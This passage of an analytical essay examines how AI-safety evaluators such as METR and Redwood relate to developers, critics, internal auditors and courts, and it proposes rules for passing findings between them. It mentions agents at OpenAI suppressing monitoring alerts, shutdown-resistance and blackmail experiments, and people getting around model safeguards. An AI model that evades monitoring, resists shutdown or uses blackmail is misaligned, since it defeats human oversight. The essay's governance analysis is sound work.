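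Defenders answered that legislators, not evaluators, set the default. In countries such as Britain and the United States, companies may generally do whatever the law does not forbid. American drug makers have had to show that new medicines are safe since 1938 and that they work since 1962, and Congress passed both laws after public disasters. This answer is good but incomplete. A developer that had to prove safety would still need someone to run and check the tests, but evaluators also influence how people think about the default. Readers of a report that "found no dangerous capabilities" may take a failed search as proof of safety, and an evaluator can avoid this by stating what its tests could have missed.

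The third part concerns evaluators' independence from developers. Developers decide whether and when evaluators get access, and under what confidentiality terms. The adviser had heard from insiders who feared losing access if they spoke out. Staff move between evaluators and developers, and some of the same donors have funded both. The adviser also searched the websites of UK AISI, Apollo and METR for the word "extinction" and found no results for UK AISI, one for Apollo and two for METR.

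Dependence on access is the strongest of these points, since METR itself has said that it affected the design of its pilot. Technical measures can reduce the dependence a little. In a pilot described by MINT Research, Google could not see an evaluator's test prompts. This stops a developer from preparing for the questions, but the developer can still refuse the next test. The argument about staff is weaker. Defenders pointed out that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it. A shared background makes shared assumptions somewhat more likely, but a decision to soften a finding would be much better evidence of bias. The word count fits Morris's model, in which honest advisers avoid whatever makes them sound like alarmists, but evaluators may simply write about "catastrophic risk" instead, as METR's reviews of Anthropic do.

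According to the adviser, ControlAI now prefers to cite Palisade's results on shutdown and Anthropic's own experiments on blackmail. Those results also came from testing models, and a developer did some of the testing. ControlAI's case is therefore a good argument for funding critics separately and for making evaluators say plainly what their tests can't show, but it doesn't show that critics could manage without tests.

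### How METR and Redwood came to their roles

After its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR said it had not audited either model. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation, and with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally expected its results to influence a release. METR said its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which others could then use in audits.

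In 2024, AI Lab Watch corrected a common impression that METR regularly saw models before release. METR had done so for GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Anyone who took METR's silence about later models as a good sign was relying on checks that apparently had not happened.

METR's role has since grown towards the one people had imagined. It now reviews developers' risk reports, investigates incidents and gives technical help to the European AI Office. It gained this position without a legal mandate, as companies became more open and few other organisations could do the work.

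Redwood Research can speak more freely because, as Shlegeris says, it could survive without official relationships with developers. An organisation's role therefore depends partly on how much it needs those relationships. Donors who want blunt assessments should fund some organisations well enough to survive a developer's refusal to work with them.

### What internal audit can add

Developers can also employ their own investigators. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that works inside the company but reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had such teams for decades. The EU's code of practice already expects developers to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

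Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of checks: those on a model, those on the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and those on governance (such as who can overrule a safety decision). Checks on a model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Developers were releasing major models about every 110 days when the paper appeared, so an annual check could miss two or three releases. Governance changes slowly and costs less to examine.

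An internal auditor can track a repair for months after outside assessors have left. But the auditor reports only to the board, which may do nothing, and it is hard to stay independent in a company still run by its founders. Internal audit therefore cannot replace an outside assessor, though it can save the assessor a lot of time. The assessor should first ask for the internal auditor's list of unresolved problems, including how long each has been open.

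### How findings get lost between assessors and critics

If METR has examined a developer and reports nothing, readers have some reason to feel reassured, but if METR never examined that developer, they have learned nothing. When an assessor doesn't publish what it has left unexamined, readers can't tell these cases apart, and developers can benefit from reassurance that no examination supports.

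Critics who work from public documents can end up relying on outdated information. AI Lab Watch's 2024 account of METR's access was careful work at the time, but anyone who repeated it today would be badly wrong. ControlAI's complaint that no law requires outside audits also needs amending now that Illinois has passed such a law. Developers are quick to point out errors like these and may use them to avoid answering the rest of the critique.

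Each side may also leave the hardest statement to the other. An assessor might write that monitoring "had weaknesses" and expect critics to explain that the company should not have been running the agents it was monitoring. Critics might wait because they assume the assessor would have reported anything terrible. For example, an organisation working alone might make the statement 60 per cent of the time, while each of two organisations might make it only 30 per cent of the time because it is counting on the other. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one makes the statement is 51 per cent, so adding the second organisation makes it less likely that anyone speaks up.

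An assessor can publish a critical judgment without becoming a campaigner. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Critics could quote that judgment directly instead of inferring it from hints. Alongside the original review, METR published an updated one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and it promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion.

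### Lawsuits and official investigations

Courts and regulators can force a developer to hand over records or change its conduct, which assessors and critics cannot do. When Anthropic didn't give Rep. Casar the number of incidents he had asked for, he could only write a second letter. A regulator with subpoena power could have demanded the records, and a party to a lawsuit can ask a court to order their release. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack seeks changes that a judge could order and enforce.

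Many of the facts that lawsuits start from come from companies' disclosures. California's complaint includes OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. That is a proper use of a published fact, but it may lead other developers to publish less. METR and Redwood already worried that a harsh report on the hack would deter companies from inviting investigators in, and the prospect of a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent. Regulators can reduce the problem by giving lighter penalties to companies that report promptly, and legislators can make disclosure compulsory.

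Courts also decide narrower questions than most readers assume. A court might dismiss a case because the wrong party sued or because no statute covers the conduct, and the developer could then present the dismissal as proof that its safety work was sound. Other cases end in settlements that keep the evidence private. A public authority that settles with a developer should insist on publishing the facts the developer has admitted.

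Assessors need to prepare for lawsuits. Either side may demand their notes, and a confidentiality agreement with the developer will not usually protect the notes from a valid court order. If an assessor has passed findings privately to a campaign group that later sues, the developer will argue, with some justification, that the assessor was never neutral.

### Handover rules

The best arrangement for now is to keep assessors and critics separate, with a regulator taking over the power to compel as laws allow. Assessors should find the facts, grade their severity and say whether they support the developer's conclusions. Critics should argue about what the developer ought to do and keep asking until it answers. These rules would help findings pass from one to the other:

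- The assessor keeps a public list of which developers, models and periods it has examined, and states that its silence about anything else means nothing.
- Each finding has a reference number, the date of the evidence and the date when someone last checked it. Critics quote these dates, and ask the assessor whether an old finding still holds before they rely on it.
- The assessor words its gravest finding so that a newspaper could quote it.
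- The report says near the top whether redactions affected its conclusions, as METR did for the Hugging Face inquiry.
- Everyone outside the developer gets the findings at the same time. The assessor gives no private briefings to favoured critics, journalists or litigants.
- Critics can send the assessor questions before the work begins. The report lists those it answered, those it left out and those the developer refused to allow.
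- If a grave failure remains unrepaired after an agreed period, such as 30 days, the assessor tells any regulator with power over it and says publicly that the deadline has passed. If people are in immediate danger, it does not wait.
- The contract allows the assessor to obey court orders and legal duties to report, and requires both sides to preserve the relevant records.

METR has itself called for clearer standards on what future assessments should disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

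OpenAI's report that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts would be a good first test of these rules. An assessor would establish how often this happened, whether the agents could still do it and what they did while the alerts were suppressed, and would publish a severity grade. Critics could argue that OpenAI should stop using such agents on sensitive work until an outsider had tested the fix. OpenAI's internal auditor would tell the board each month whether the fix still worked. If OpenAI refused to give the assessor the logs, the assessor would disclose the refusal in its report, and California could ask the court for them.
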